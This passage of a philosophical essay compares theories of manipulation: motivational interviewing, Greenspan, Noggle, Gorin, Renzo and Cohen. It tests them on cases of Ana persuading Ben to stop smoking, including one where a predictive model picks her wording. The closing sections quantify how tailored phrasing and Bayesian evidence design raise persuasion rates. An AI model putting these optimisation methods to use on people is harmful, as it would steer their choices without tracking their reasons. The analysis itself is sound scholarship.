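Someone in Gina's position is easy to exploit. In a passage quoted in DemystifySci's *become your future self*, Callard calls aspirants "characteristically needy people" because they can see that their own ideas of what is valuable are inadequate and so depend on teachers and coaches. A recruit to a sect may feel the same way, and the sect's leader may also promise the recruit that he will understand later. Snook's distinction helps separate the two cases, because the music teacher wants Gina to value the music for what she comes to hear in it,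 while the leader wants devotion whatever the recruit finds.

*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review, calls Callard's theory "more baffling than enlightening" and objects that her aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually without wanting to engage in them. If most learners already enjoy something about what they are learning, their consent is less puzzling. Gina could judge the course by whether it gave her more of what she already liked.

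### Motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing is a counselling method for people who are in two minds about changing something, such as how much they drink. Miller and Rose, in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, distinguish its technique from the empathetic relationship in which the counsellor uses it. Black and Forsberg (2020), in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, describe four overlapping processes. If Ben went to a counsellor about his smoking, they would go roughly like this:

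1. Engaging: the counsellor gets to know Ben and establishes a working relationship.
2. Focusing: they settle on a subject, in this case stopping smoking.
3. Evoking: the counsellor draws out Ben's own arguments for stopping, known as "change talk", and takes care not to draw out "sustain talk", his arguments for carrying on.
4. Planning: Ben commits himself to stopping and they work out how he will do it.

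Suppose Ben says that his daughter hates the smell of smoke but that cigarette breaks are the only rest he gets at work. A neutral listener might ask about both, but the counsellor asks about his daughter. The counsellor asks open questions, praises his strengths and efforts, and reflects some of what he says back to him. Her occasional summaries may consist largely of reasons for stopping, in Ben's own words. She has told him nothing false and may have offered no arguments of her own.

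Black and Asgeir Helgason argued in 2018 that this can distort a client's decision by playing down good reasons against the change. It isn't quite what Breakey calls rational manipulation, because Ben knows about the cigarette breaks and brought them up himself. Half an hour of hearing himself argue for one side might still affect his judgement.

William Miller, the method's founder, had raised the ethical question in 1994 in *Motivational Interviewing: III. On the Ethics of Motivational Intervention*. He observes that the "problem of motivation" typically arises when a therapist thinks a client needs to change and the client doesn't agree. In *Motivational Interviewing: A Special Ethical Dilemma?*, Withers takes up Miller's discussion of what is manipulative about the method and describes how it makes clients notice the conflict between their behavior and their wider goals.

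Miller and his co-author Stephen Rollnick reply that the method has no basis for working unless the change is in some way consistent with the client's own goals or values. On this view, the counsellor can't make Ben want anything he has no reason to want. They also require her to pursue his welfare rather than her own interests, and to respect his right to decide. They say it would be unethical to use the method to sell a product, fill beds in a private clinic or obtain consent to research. In *Conversations about Change*, Miller and Rollnick (2013) regard trying to motivate other people as one of the primary functions of language.

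Black and Forsberg find the first part of the reply implausible. A counsellor who selectively encourages remarks in favour of a change may influence what the client does, even if they have little to do with the client's deepest values. Most people also have some value that would fit almost any goal. A bookmaker could use the method to get a man who loves thrills to give his own reasons for placing a large bet. If agreement with the client's values were enough to justify using the method, there would be no reason to keep it out of sales.

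The requirement to care about the client's welfare would rule out the bookmaker, but not a kind person who is mistaken. A cancer specialist might wrongly believe that another round of chemotherapy would be best for her patient. Even if she were right, he might not want it, and then respecting his decision would conflict with pursuing his welfare. Black and Forsberg conclude that practitioners should admit that the method may sometimes manipulate people and discuss openly when the benefits justify it. They think it is acceptable to steer people towards taking their HIV medication, for example, and always permissible to steer a client towards warning sexual partners whom he might infect. For other decisions about revealing a diagnosis, they consider a version called "decisional balance", in which the counsellor helps the client decide without steering him.

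Which version is appropriate depends largely on why Ben came. If he came to stop smoking, steering him towards stopping is the service he asked for. The counsellor could tell him beforehand that she would ask mostly about his reasons for stopping, and this wouldn't obviously spoil the method. If he came to decide whether to stop, or if his employer sent him, steering him would take over a decision he hadn't handed to her, and decisional balance would suit him better. This also helps explain why using the method to obtain consent is especially objectionable. A researcher who steered someone into agreeing couldn't then use the agreement to justify the steering.

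### The terms of a relationship

Friends don't usually discuss what they may do to cheer each other up, but Greenspan thinks the terms of a relationship still affect which sorts of influence are fair. In her view, when manipulation is wrong, it is because the manipulator sets unfair terms of social exchange, much as a trader does by fixing prices. We normally let other people's reactions affect how our options look to us, and a manipulator uses this to take more than a fair share of power over someone else's choice.

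This explains why the same tactic can be fine from one person and objectionable from another. A friend may draw your attention to the bright side of things when you are depressed, because that is partly what friends are for. An estate agent would not be entitled to do the same to hurry a grieving widow into selling her house. Greenspan is also more lenient towards subordinates. If a boss would never consider an employee's ideas, she may only be making up for that unfairness when she lets him think her idea was his.

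Her account also covers influence that the target can see. She describes a colleague who always asks for your agreement just before you teach, looking so agitated that you become agitated too. Even if you have learned to say "not now", he has interfered with your thinking in a way you never agreed to. She also describes a boss who presents every unpleasant task as a kindness, on the grounds that he could have assigned something worse, and makes his employees talk as if they had volunteered. They know what he is doing, but he has made it very hard for them to say so.

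Knowing about the influence and approving of it do not always remove the complaint either. Greenspan imagines a woman known for her high academic standards. Her colleagues want to refuse tenure to a female candidate without seeming to criticise her, so they put this woman in charge of the committee. She knows why they chose her, is proud of her standards and agrees with them about the candidate, but she may still resent being their puppet.

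A difficulty for this view is that the accepted terms of a relationship can themselves be unfair. The members of a sect may all accept that their leader's role includes remaking their values. Greenspan acknowledges that some people get licence to manipulate from an outside authority in an unfair system, and she leaves those cases open. She also gives no way of measuring a fair share of power. So besides finding out what a coach or leader may normally do, we have to ask whether the people under his influence can question the arrangement and leave it.

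With that qualification, her view explains the difference between cases 2 and 3 better than the rule that the influencer must add nothing. Some additions are harmless. Ana may become a better coach by working with Ben, for instance, and he has no reason to mind. But the addition in case 3 changes the terms of the coaching. Ben gave Ana unusual influence over how he thinks and feels about cigarettes on the understanding that she would use it for him, and the gum maker is now paying for some of that influence. Ben can't object, ask for a lower fee or find another coach, because he doesn't know about the payment. If Ana had told him about the money at the start and he had accepted it, the sponsor would be the only difference between cases 2 and 3.

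Ana could also act wrongly in case 2 without anyone paying her. Greenspan imagines Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that he can hear the sirens safely, and his crew using the chance to mutiny. He gave them power over him for one purpose and they used it for another. Ben hired Ana to help him stop smoking. She would be doing something similar to the crew, though much less serious, if she began using the sessions to change his diet and his choice of friends without telling him, even if he turned out to be grateful.

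## How the influence works on the target's judgement

Ben hired Ana to change how he feels about cigarettes, so he can't complain merely because his feelings have changed. But if she had changed them by whispering to him every night as he fell asleep, he might object that she had bypassed his judgement, when he had hired her to help him decide. In case 5 she doesn't bypass his judgement. He hears every word of her nagging and gives in, but he may still feel that he never really made up his mind to stop.

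Both complaints are about what Ana did to Ben's judgement, but they seem to be different complaints. Philosophers who define manipulation by its effect on judgement have struggled to find one effect that covers both.

### Going round someone's reason

According to a popular idea, which Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, traces to Lawrence Stern, a manipulator either bypasses or subverts the target's reason. Bypassing fits influences that involve no reasoning. An advertisement that flashed "Drink Coke" too quickly for anyone to notice would clearly be manipulative if it led people to buy some, though real subliminal messages are almost certainly much weaker than their reputation. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, discusses Alfred Mele's story of a dean who hires psychologists to brainwash an academic, Beth, into working harder. They don't offer Beth any reasons,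 and their method doesn't depend on her ability to recognise them.

Guilt trips don't fit the view that manipulation bypasses reason. When Janice's father makes her feel guilty about her holiday in Brazil, she weighs her parents' fear against the trip, perhaps badly, and cancels. Gorin's own counterexample is a politician who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious voters. They infer that he is like them and vote for him. His plan depends on their drawing that inference, so he hasn't bypassed their reason.

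Widening the definition to cover any influence that doesn't work by giving reasons would make it too broad. It would then be manipulation to show a smoker who already knew the facts a graphic picture of what smoking does, or to ask a child how she would feel if someone took her toy. Cohen thinks it would make all speech manipulative, because hearers rely on things that aren't arguments, such as tone of voice, to tell whether a remark is an order or a plea.

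The obvious reply is that feelings can be part of good reasoning. Someone who feels nothing when he looks at the picture may have understood the danger less well than someone who shudders. This seems right, but then we need to know which appeals to feeling improve a person's judgement and which make it worse, and the idea of "bypassing" doesn't help us tell.

### Leading someone astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, offered a way to tell. Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings:

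- a belief should be true, and a person should attend to it only if it is relevant to the matter in hand;
- a desire should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do; and
- an emotion should suit the situation, and should make things stand out only as much as they matter.

A manipulator tries to give his target a faulty mental state, meaning a belief, emotion, desire or pattern of attention that doesn't fit the facts or the situation.

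Deception is the simplest example, but the account works best for manipulation that involves no falsehood. Suppose Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit over the holidays. Jill is worried that her employer is about to lay people off, and Jack mentions the possible layoffs so that she will be too anxious to argue. What he says is true, and her anxiety may be entirely reasonable. But the anxiety has nothing to do with whose family they should visit, and Jack wants it to affect her decision.

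The same method can be harmless when someone uses it to improve another person's judgement. If a woman describes starving children vividly so that a friend will give their suffering the weight it deserves, she is working on his feelings just as Jack works on Jill's. Noggle calls this non-rational counselling. This difference in purpose explains why Barnhill can treat Janice's two stories differently, since Janice ought to feel guilty about embezzling money but not very guilty about going to Brazil.

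Barnhill's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, adds that the person must fall short in a way that is typically against her own interests, or probably so in the circumstances. Claudia Mills focused instead on the reasons a manipulator offers, which he knows to be bad and disguises as good ones. This fits a dishonest salesman well, but Noggle objects that many manipulators don't offer reasons at all. For instance, the psychology class that conditioned its professor to move didn't offer him any reason to do so.

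### Whose mistake is it?

People disagree about how much guilt or fear a situation deserves, so a definition of manipulation in terms of faulty mental states has to specify whose standards count. Noggle chose the influencer's. He thought manipulation should work like lying, since someone who says what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. He also thought forbidding manipulation was pointless unless people could tell when they were doing it.

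This has some odd results. A sincere racist who stirs up his neighbours' fear of immigrants isn't manipulating them, because he thinks they ought to be afraid. Noggle accepts this, and says the man may be worse than a manipulator. He says much the same about children who sulk because they believe their wishes matter more than other people's. Gillian Brock suggested another case to him, an advertiser who uses emotional imagery and sincerely believes in the product. Noggle said this wasn't manipulation either, though he seemed to doubt that such advertisers exist.

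Jason Hanna judges the fault objectively. On his view, influence is manipulative, at least in some cases, if someone intentionally uses non-rational means that in fact make the target's deliberation worse. The racist is then a manipulator, and so is Janice's father in the version of the story where he thinks she deserves all her guilt. A teacher who passes on a mistake from an out-of-date textbook needn't be one, because the means have to be non-rational. But someone can count as a manipulator because of an honest error about how much fear is appropriate, which is a harsh judgement of, say, a nervous mother.

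Barnhill thinks we use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point, and she is probably right. To judge whether Janice's father was being underhand, we need to know his standards, but to judge whether Janice should reconsider her decision, we need to know whether her guilt was in fact excessive.

On either standard, requiring the influencer to intend the target to make a mistake repairs the definition of manipulation as acting with the intention of producing an effect. That definition included everyone who asks for a window to be closed. The repaired definition excludes such requests, because they can succeed without anybody making a mistake. It also covers some manipulation that happens in full view, which a definition based on hidden intentions could not easily do. In Noggle's example, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing restaurants, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn.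 Gretel already knew what he wanted to eat and can see that he is sulking, but he hopes that sympathy will make his wishes seem more important to her than they should be on her night.

Cohen argues that Noggle's account is both too broad and too narrow. To show that it is too broad, he describes a man in a bad mood who is waiting to cross the road when a stranger asks whether the street leads to the market. The man knows that it does, but says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. On Noggle's account this is manipulation, because the man has deliberately given the stranger a false belief. Cohen thinks the man has merely lied to get rid of the stranger, and it would indeed be odd for the stranger to complain of manipulation.

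The other objection is more important for case 6. A beggar has learned to follow people until they are most likely to give. He watches a family go into an expensive chocolate shop and approaches the father at the counter. The father prefers to give to organisations and wouldn't have stopped in the street. But now his hand is in his pocket, his children are watching, and the chocolates look extravagant beside a man who needs money, so he gives. Cohen says the beggar has manipulated him, although the father believes nothing false and acts on his own values.

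A defender of Noggle could disagree and say that the beggar only chose a moment when the father would notice something that always mattered, which is a kind of counselling. The father's reasoning seems to have been sound, so anyone who still feels that the beggar manipulated him must be objecting to how well the beggar understood him or to how the beggar used that understanding.

### Pressure

Faden, Beauchamp and King's reluctant patient needn't have a faulty mental state either, since he may be right that refusing the drug would upset his doctor. They call the influence on him manipulation because it lies between persuading him and forcing him. In Kligman and Culver's account, the influencer has stopped trying in good faith to convince the target, and instead tries to get his agreement by putting pressure on whichever of his motives will make him give in.

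Pressure accounts fit nagging and peer pressure, where everyone can see what is going on. They also explain Hansel's sulking more simply: Gretel will have an unpleasant evening unless she gives in. But most defenders of these accounts claim only that some manipulation is pressure. A man who lists his preferred option first, because people tend to choose whatever comes first, puts no pressure on anybody.

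The amount of pressure is also a poor guide to whether influence is coercive. In Cohen's example, a gang member threatens to beat a man up unless he hands over his shoes, while a rich man, for amusement, offers him a million dollars for them. Only the threat is coercion, even though the offer may be much harder to resist.

Telling someone that refusing will have a bad consequence for him is also not manipulative in itself. Ana might tell Ben that she will move out if he keeps smoking in the flat. If she can't stand the smoke and would leave anyway, she is telling him about a consequence he would want to consider. If she has no wish to leave and makes the threat only to frighten him, she has added a penalty for smoking to get him to stop. She could use the same words in both cases, and Ben might have trouble telling which case he was in.

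In a 1978 paper, Joel Rudinow narrowed the account by requiring the influencer to aim the pressure at some supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. Since this doesn't cover trickery, he defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This definition covers both kinds of influence, but it doesn't explain why people use one word for two such different things.

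### Giving in as a mistake

In a 2025 book, Noggle tried to answer this by treating giving in to pressure as another kind of mistake. The mistake is weakness of will, or akrasia, which means acting against one's own judgement about what is best.

On Noggle's account, manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Someone who tricks a parent into buying a phone gets him to adopt a faulty mental state, while a teenager who nags him for one gets him to choose against his own judgement. If the nagging were so unbearable that buying the phone was the lesser evil, giving in would be sensible. Usually it isn't that bad. The parent thinks that even a weekend of nagging is better than paying for the phone, but he overreacts to a small annoyance and buys it on Saturday afternoon to get some immediate peace.

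Cohen doubts this view, in reply to an earlier statement of it. In his example, a woman wants the family to go camping and her husband doesn't. While they are discussing it, she calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer. The husband decides that going is better than disappointing them, and he is right. He has shown no weakness and made no mistake, but most people would say that his wife manipulated him.

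Noggle might answer that she changed his situation without interfering with his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a case of Rudinow's, in which a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is suicidal. The officer believes him. The psychiatrist doesn't, but the hospital's rules require her to admit anyone the police bring in with such a report. In his 1996 paper, Noggle preferred to call changing someone's situation in this way "maneuvering", and compared it to herding cattle rather than riding a horse.

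The reluctant patient may not count as manipulated on this account either. His doctor has changed his situation too, by making it impossible for him both to refuse the drug and to please her. If he judges correctly that pleasing her is worth taking one pill, he hasn't made a mistake, and an account meant to explain pressure would have to exclude one of the best-known examples of it. The nagging teenager raises another problem. If he nags so relentlessly that buying the phone becomes the sensible choice, the parent no longer acts against his own judgement, so on this account the extra nagging means the teenager is no longer manipulating him.

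Cohen describes another case in which the target does what he thinks best. A man can't bring himself to make a final decision, though everyone, including him, can see which option suits him. A friend who worries that the man will lose the chance hurries and prods him until he shouts "Okay, okay, okay" and chooses that option. Cohen counts this pressure as manipulation, even though it helps the man overcome his weakness instead of exploiting it.

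### Good reasons, used because they work

Mills wrote that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", and concluded that he is willing to use bad ones. Gorin pointed out that a manipulator will use a good reason just as readily if it works better.

In Gorin's example, a politician called Green cares only about global warming but knows she can't win an election on it. She asks pollsters which policies voters want and decides in advance to support whatever is popular, except on greenhouse gases. She then defends these policies with persuasive arguments. Gorin stipulates that they are also the correct policies, so the people who vote for her because of them have good reasons to do so. Once in office, she starts cutting emissions, which most of those voters oppose. In another example, someone spends two months giving a friend sound arguments and sensible advice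 so that the friend will later believe an enormous lie, but has to leave the country before telling it. The friend has heard only the truth, but would probably feel manipulated if he found out about the plan.

Gorin thinks that these people manipulate because their influence deliberately fails to track reasons, meaning that it doesn't depend in the right way on whether the reasons are any good. Green would have argued as hard for bad policies if the polls had favoured them. (Klenk's carelessness account is similar, though he doesn't require the failure to be deliberate.) Gorin's later definition, which Cohen quotes, says that A manipulates B into doing something if A deliberately influences B to do it without coercion, and one of the following is true:

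1. A believes that B doesn't have sufficient reason to do it.
2. A believes that B does have sufficient reason, but that isn't what motivates A.
3. B's reason does motivate A, but A deliberately leads B to act on some other reason.
4. A uses a means of influence that doesn't reliably track reasons.

Green meets the second condition. The third seems too strong even for case 1. Ana asks Ben to stop smoking because it is bad for him, but someone who makes a request partly hopes that the other person will act because she asked. The fourth condition covers things like background music, but Cohen points out that it also covers an encouraging pat on the shoulder.

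The definition also leaves out how a conversation began. In two cases Cohen describes, David hopes to see a friend of Dina's at a party, and the friend will probably come if Dina does. He tells Dina, truthfully, that people worth meeting will be there. If she had asked him whether to go, this would be good advice, even though he also had his own motive for giving it. If he sought her out to tell her, knowing that she was attracted to him, it looks much more like manipulation, although his motive and the reasons he gives her are the same in both cases.

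Concealment may also explain more about Gorin's examples than he allows. If Green had told the voters, "I will support whatever policies you like, as long as I can cut emissions", she would have cared just as little about the quality of those policies. But she would have been offering a bargain, and few people would call that manipulation.

Massimo Renzo, also writing in 2025, keeps the idea of responding to reasons, but on his account the failure to respond is the target's. A manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. He relies on her practical agency, which is her ability to decide what to do in light of reasons and then do it. Iago could not use a brainwashed Othello in the same way, because his plan requires Othello to look at the handkerchief, think about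 it and draw conclusions. Renzo's account improves on the bypassing account by explaining how manipulation can work against someone's reason while depending on it.

In one of Gorin's cases, whether the target misses any reasons depends on which reasons count. Jacques believes that life would be pointless if God did not exist. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, gives him the best arguments against God's existence, hoping that Jacques will kill himself, and Jacques does. Jacques reasoned correctly from what he believed. But if he had reasons to live that he had never appreciated, James exploited his failure to respond to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that this approach is hard to assess until its defenders say what kind of reasons they mean.

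Cohen devised a case against Gorin that is also awkward for Renzo. Michael gives Rachel excellent advice, to take a master's degree until the job market improves, and he plans to do the same. He has noticed that she always does the opposite of what he does, so he hides his enthusiasm in case she guesses his plans and rejects the idea. Cohen thinks this is manipulative. Michael is managing her, but he does it to stop her from making a mistake, and she takes the advice because it is good.

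### Being operated like a machine

Given so many counterexamples, perhaps no definition will work. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation is connected with deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and several other features, but that no single one is necessary or sufficient for it. In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, Cohen (2025) offers an account of what holds these features together. He argues that when we call something manipulation, we see one person as influencing another as though operating a machine.

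Cohen lists ten features that contribute to this impression. Two of them are the kind of intention the influencer has and how intense it is. The others are whether he

- gets into the target's head;
- exploits a psychological vulnerability;
- bypasses or subverts the target's rational control;
- keeps the influence from being transparent;
- affects the target in certain ways, particularly unwelcome ones;
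- acts for his own sake;
- makes the target a pawn in a larger plan; and
- influences someone who had little reason to expect it.

The more of these features an act has, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation, though there is no exact point at which manipulation begins. The beggar's behaviour in the chocolate shop has many of them, while the reply "No clue!" has hardly any, since the man who gave it took no interest in what was going on in the stranger's mind.

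This account describes how people use the word better than any of the definitions do, but it is less useful when people disagree. If one person sees the father as a customer who happened to feel generous and another sees him as a puppet, they can go through the list together, but it doesn't include how much each feature counts. Cohen thinks we settle this by perception, which may be true but won't help two people who perceive the case differently.

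Barnhill has suggested that for practical purposes we can find the feature that made someone complain of manipulation, and ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable, without settling this question. A person could follow this advice without accepting Cohen's theory, even while hoping that somebody will find a definition.

### The nagging and the modelled request

None of these philosophers discusses Ana and Ben, but their accounts imply fairly definite answers about cases 5 and 6. Gorin and Renzo disagree, so their accounts have separate rows in the table.

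| Account | Case 5: Ana nags Ben until he gives in | Case 6: Ana sends the wording that her model picked |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Not manipulation | Not manipulation, unless the wording works like a reflex |
| Trickery | Only if the nagging is meant to distort his judgement | Not by Ana's standards; possibly by objective ones |
| Pressure | Manipulation | Not manipulation, unless the wording makes it costly to refuse |
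| Induced mistake | Only if Ben gives in against his own judgement | Only if the wording works through a mistake |
| Tracking reasons (Gorin) | Manipulation | Probably manipulation |
| Exploiting agency (Renzo) | Manipulation if Ana means him to stop for the wrong reason | Only if she means the wording to make him respond badly to his reasons |
| Operating a machine (Cohen) | A borderline case | Closer to a typical case |

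Whether Ana's nagging counts as manipulation depends heavily on what Ben thought beforehand. Suppose he believed that the pleasure of smoking was worth the risk, and gave in because he was tired. He acted against his own judgement, so on Noggle's 2025 account Ana manipulated him, even if his judgement was wrong and stopping was good for him. Now suppose he had believed for years that he ought to stop. Then he was being weak every time he lit a cigarette, and the nagging got him to do what he already thought best. This isn't manipulation on Noggle's account, although Ana may have said exactly the same things as in the first case, but it is on the pressure account. Ben could also have calmly decided that a quiet flat was worth more to him than cigarettes, in which case he made neither kind of mistake.

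Renzo's account can still find fault with the nagging when Ben has always wanted to stop. Ben's health is an excellent reason to stop, but Ana's nagging gets him to stop for the sake of peace and quiet instead. She needn't intend this, since some people nag because they think the other person will take the reason seriously if he hears it often enough.

Case 6 is difficult because Ana doesn't know why the winning message won. Suppose it was "Would you stop before your daughter's birthday?" It may have won because Ben loves his daughter and the date reminded him how much he wants to be healthy for her. Or it may have won because he has a quirk that makes him agree to almost anything with a deadline. The model predicted that he would say yes, and Ana didn't ask for an explanation. If Ben agreed because of his daughter, he responded to a reason. If he agreed because of the deadline, he was moved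 by something that has no bearing on whether to smoke, and an objective version of the trickery account could count that as manipulation. By Ana's own standards it isn't, because she never tried to produce a mistake, although she didn't mind whether there was one.

Gorin's fourth condition applies even if we know none of this. Ana chose whatever wording would succeed, and that method doesn't reliably track reasons, even if the wording happened to give Ben a good one. She could meet this objection by having the model explain its predictions, discarding every message that worked through a quirk, and sending the best of the messages that helped Ben see a reason. The trickery account and Renzo's would then give no grounds for objecting to what she did, and Gorin's fourth condition would probably no longer apply.

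On Cohen's account, she would have improved matters less. She would no longer be exploiting a vulnerability or subverting Ben's reasoning, but she would still have gone through thousands of his possible reactions before speaking to him, which is getting into his head about as thoroughly as anyone could. And unless she told him about the model, he would have had no reason to expect that someone who seemed to be asking a simple favour had used one.

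## How much a detailed model of a person adds to persuasion

Nobody has a full model of anyone, so case 6 is imaginary, but rough models are common. A wife knows which evenings are bad for asking her husband a favour, and an online shop predicts which customers will open an email about shoes. Two small calculations, one about choosing words and the other about choosing evidence, help estimate how much such predictions add to someone's power to persuade and how much more a nearly exact one would add.

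### Choosing the best of a hundred phrasings

Suppose Ana writes a hundred truthful requests that Ben stop smoking. (The numbers here are invented.) On average, a request has a 30% chance of success. The chances roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so about two thirds of the requests have between a 20% and a 40% chance.

If Ana picks a phrasing at random, her chance of success is 30%. If she knew how good each one was, she would send the best. The highest of a hundred random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Here that distance is 25 points, so the best phrasing succeeds about 55% of the time.

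Any real predictor will make mistakes. Let r be the correlation between its scores and the phrasings' true chances, so that r is 0 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one. The phrasing with the top score will still score about 2.5 standard deviations above average. But part of that high score is luck, and on average the phrasing's true chance is only r times as far above the mean as its score is. This gives a simple formula:

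expected success rate = 30% + (r × 25 points)

With r = 0.2 Ana succeeds 35% of the time, with r = 0.5 about 43%, and with r = 1 about 55%.

Writing more phrasings does little to make up for weak predictions. The best of 10,000 phrasings is about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, so with r = 0.2 Ana would reach just under 38%. Writing a hundred times as many messages would gain her less than three percentage points.

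Ana may not need to know much about Ben, because some phrasings work better on nearly everyone. Suppose that half the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in the phrasings' chances of success comes from these general differences, and the other half from Ben's peculiarities. A predictor that captured the general half perfectly but included nothing about Ben would have a correlation of about 0.71 (the square root of one half) with the true chances. That would bring Ana to about 48%, and knowing everything about Ben would add only 7 points more. If just a tenth of the variance were general, the same kind of predictor would bring her to 38%, and knowing everything about Ben would add 17 points. An experiment that measures the value of knowing someone therefore has to compare the same persuader with and without that knowledge. If a well-informed expert beats an uninformed amateur, the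 expert's general skill may explain the difference.

Even r = 1 falls short of a full model. With r = 1, Ana knows that a phrasing has a 55% chance of working, but not whether it will work tonight. With a full model she would know that too, and how much this helps her depends on where the uncertainty came from. If 30 of the hundred phrasings would work on Ben tonight, she only has to find one of them, and she is almost certain to succeed. If instead Ben is in the mood to agree on three evenings out of ten, however she puts it, the choice of words gains her nothing, though she could still use the model to choose which evening to ask.

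### A prosecutor who knows the judge

A persuader can also choose what evidence to gather. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. He and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge thinks convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is more than 50% likely. At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she convicts. The prosecutor decides whom to call as witnesses and which forensic tests to run, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows how the investigation works and why he chose it.

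Take 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty. Without an investigation the judge acquits them all, and with a perfect one she convicts 30. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that is deliberately imperfect and reports either "guilty" or "innocent":

1. He makes sure that all 30 guilty defendants get the report "guilty", since he has no reason to let any of them go.
2. He also wants "guilty" reports on as many innocent defendants as he can get. Call this number x.
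3. The judge convicts on a "guilty" report only if at least half the people who get one are guilty, so 30 / (30 + x) must be at least 0.5.
4. The largest x that satisfies this is 30.

The investigation therefore reports "guilty" for 60 defendants, and the judge convicts all 60, although she knows that half of them are innocent. She has not been misled. She is certain that 40 defendants are innocent and thinks each of the other 60 has a 50% chance of being guilty, so across all 100 the average probability of guilt is still the 30% she started with. If she is rational, the average must equal her starting belief, but the prosecutor can choose how her beliefs are spread around it.

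If the judge instead convicts only when she is at least 60% sure, the same investigation produces no convictions, because a "guilty" report makes her only 50% sure. An investigation designed for this judge can report x innocent defendants as guilty along with the 30 guilty ones, as long as 30 / (30 + x) is at least 0.6. So x can be at most 20, and she convicts 50. In general, the highest achievable conviction rate is the share of guilty defendants divided by the judge's threshold, as long as the threshold is higher than that share.

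| Investigation | Innocent defendants reported guilty | Convictions if she needs 50% | Convictions if she needs 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect | 0 of 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Built for a 50% threshold | 30 of 70 | 60 | 0 |
| Built for a 60% threshold | 20 of 70 | 50 | 50 |

How much the prosecutor gains from knowing the judge's threshold depends on what he would have done otherwise. If he would have wrongly assumed a threshold of 50%, learning the true one raises his convictions from zero to 50. If he would have chosen a perfect investigation to be safe, he gains 20 convictions.

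Knowing the judge's threshold helps the prosecutor much less if he thinks the two thresholds are equally likely. Without that knowledge, he should build for 60%, which gets 50 convictions per hundred cases from either judge. Building for 50% would get 60 convictions from one judge and none from the other, an average of 30. If he found out which judge he faced, he would get 60 half the time and 50 the other half, an average of 55. The knowledge therefore adds only five convictions per hundred cases for a prosecutor who already knows how uncertain he is. Kamenica and Gentzkow also treat uncertainty about the judge by averaging over her possible responses.

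Robertson (2018), in *Wrongful Conviction, Persuasion and Loss Aversion*, considers a judge who hates convicting the innocent. He assumes that such a mistake weighs 2.75 times as much with her as a just verdict, a figure taken from experiments on how people feel about losses. She then needs to be about 79% sure of guilt to convict. The prosecutor's best investigation gets 38 convictions and reports "guilty" for only 11% of innocent defendants. A prosecutor who underestimates her aversion gets no convictions, while one who overestimates it gets fewer than he could have. Robertson doubts that a prosecutor could judge her aversion correctly without dealing with her repeatedly.

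Past behaviour can be a poor guide to what a persuader needs to know. In an example from *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), a new prosecutor knows that the court convicts 40% of defendants but not how many are guilty. The judge convicts when she thinks a defendant is at least 50% likely to be guilty. If earlier prosecutors all designed their investigations to win as many convictions as possible, only half of those convicted were guilty and none of those acquitted were, so 20% of defendants are guilty. But if every convicted defendant was guilty and the judge was almost 50% sure of the guilt of each one she acquitted, the figure could be nearly 70%.

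Ana could do something similar without telling Ben anything false. Suppose he will quit smoking if he is at least 50% sure that it has already damaged his lungs. She could pay for a scan that never misses damage but often reports it in healthy lungs, tell Ben how often it is wrong, and show him the result. If she knew his threshold exactly, she could choose a scan just reliable enough that a positive result would persuade him to quit.

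Ben would get little out of it. The judge in the original example is right about 70 defendants out of 100: the 40 she acquits and half of the 60 she convicts. She would also have been right about 70 if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. Because the prosecutor knows her threshold, he can give her evidence that changes her verdicts without making them more accurate. But this depends on him controlling all the evidence. The report leaves her exactly undecided, so even a little extra information of her own would help her, and Ben could get a second scan.

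### Finding the right facts

The prosecutor's problem was easy because there were only two possibilities and one number to learn about the judge. Real persuaders have many facts to choose from, and one fact can change the significance of another. If Ben hears that his grandfather smoked until he was 90, he may feel safer, but less so if he then hears that his grandfather's three brothers smoked and died in their fifties.

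Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, asks how difficult it is to choose facts that will persuade a listener. The persuader has a collection of facts and wants to know whether any selection of them would raise the listener's belief in a claim to a given level. With 30 facts there are more than a billion selections. Wojtowicz argues that this problem is NP-complete. Roughly, this means a proposed selection is quick to check, but no known method always finds one that works quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. He thinks this helps explain why law, advertising and politics employ so many clever people. It would also explain how someone can be persuaded by facts that were already available to him, since he had never put them together in that way.

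The proof as printed seems to have a gap. It is meant to show that anyone who could solve every persuasion problem quickly could also solve the exact cover puzzle, which requires choosing groups so that everybody is in exactly one of them. But the construction guarantees only that nobody is in all of the chosen groups, a much weaker condition.

The conclusion still follows from a different problem. Suppose each fact Ana could mention removes some of Ben's doubts but also slightly weakens her case. To convince him, she must remove every doubt using only a few facts. This is the set-cover problem, which is also NP-complete, so persuasion is at least as hard.

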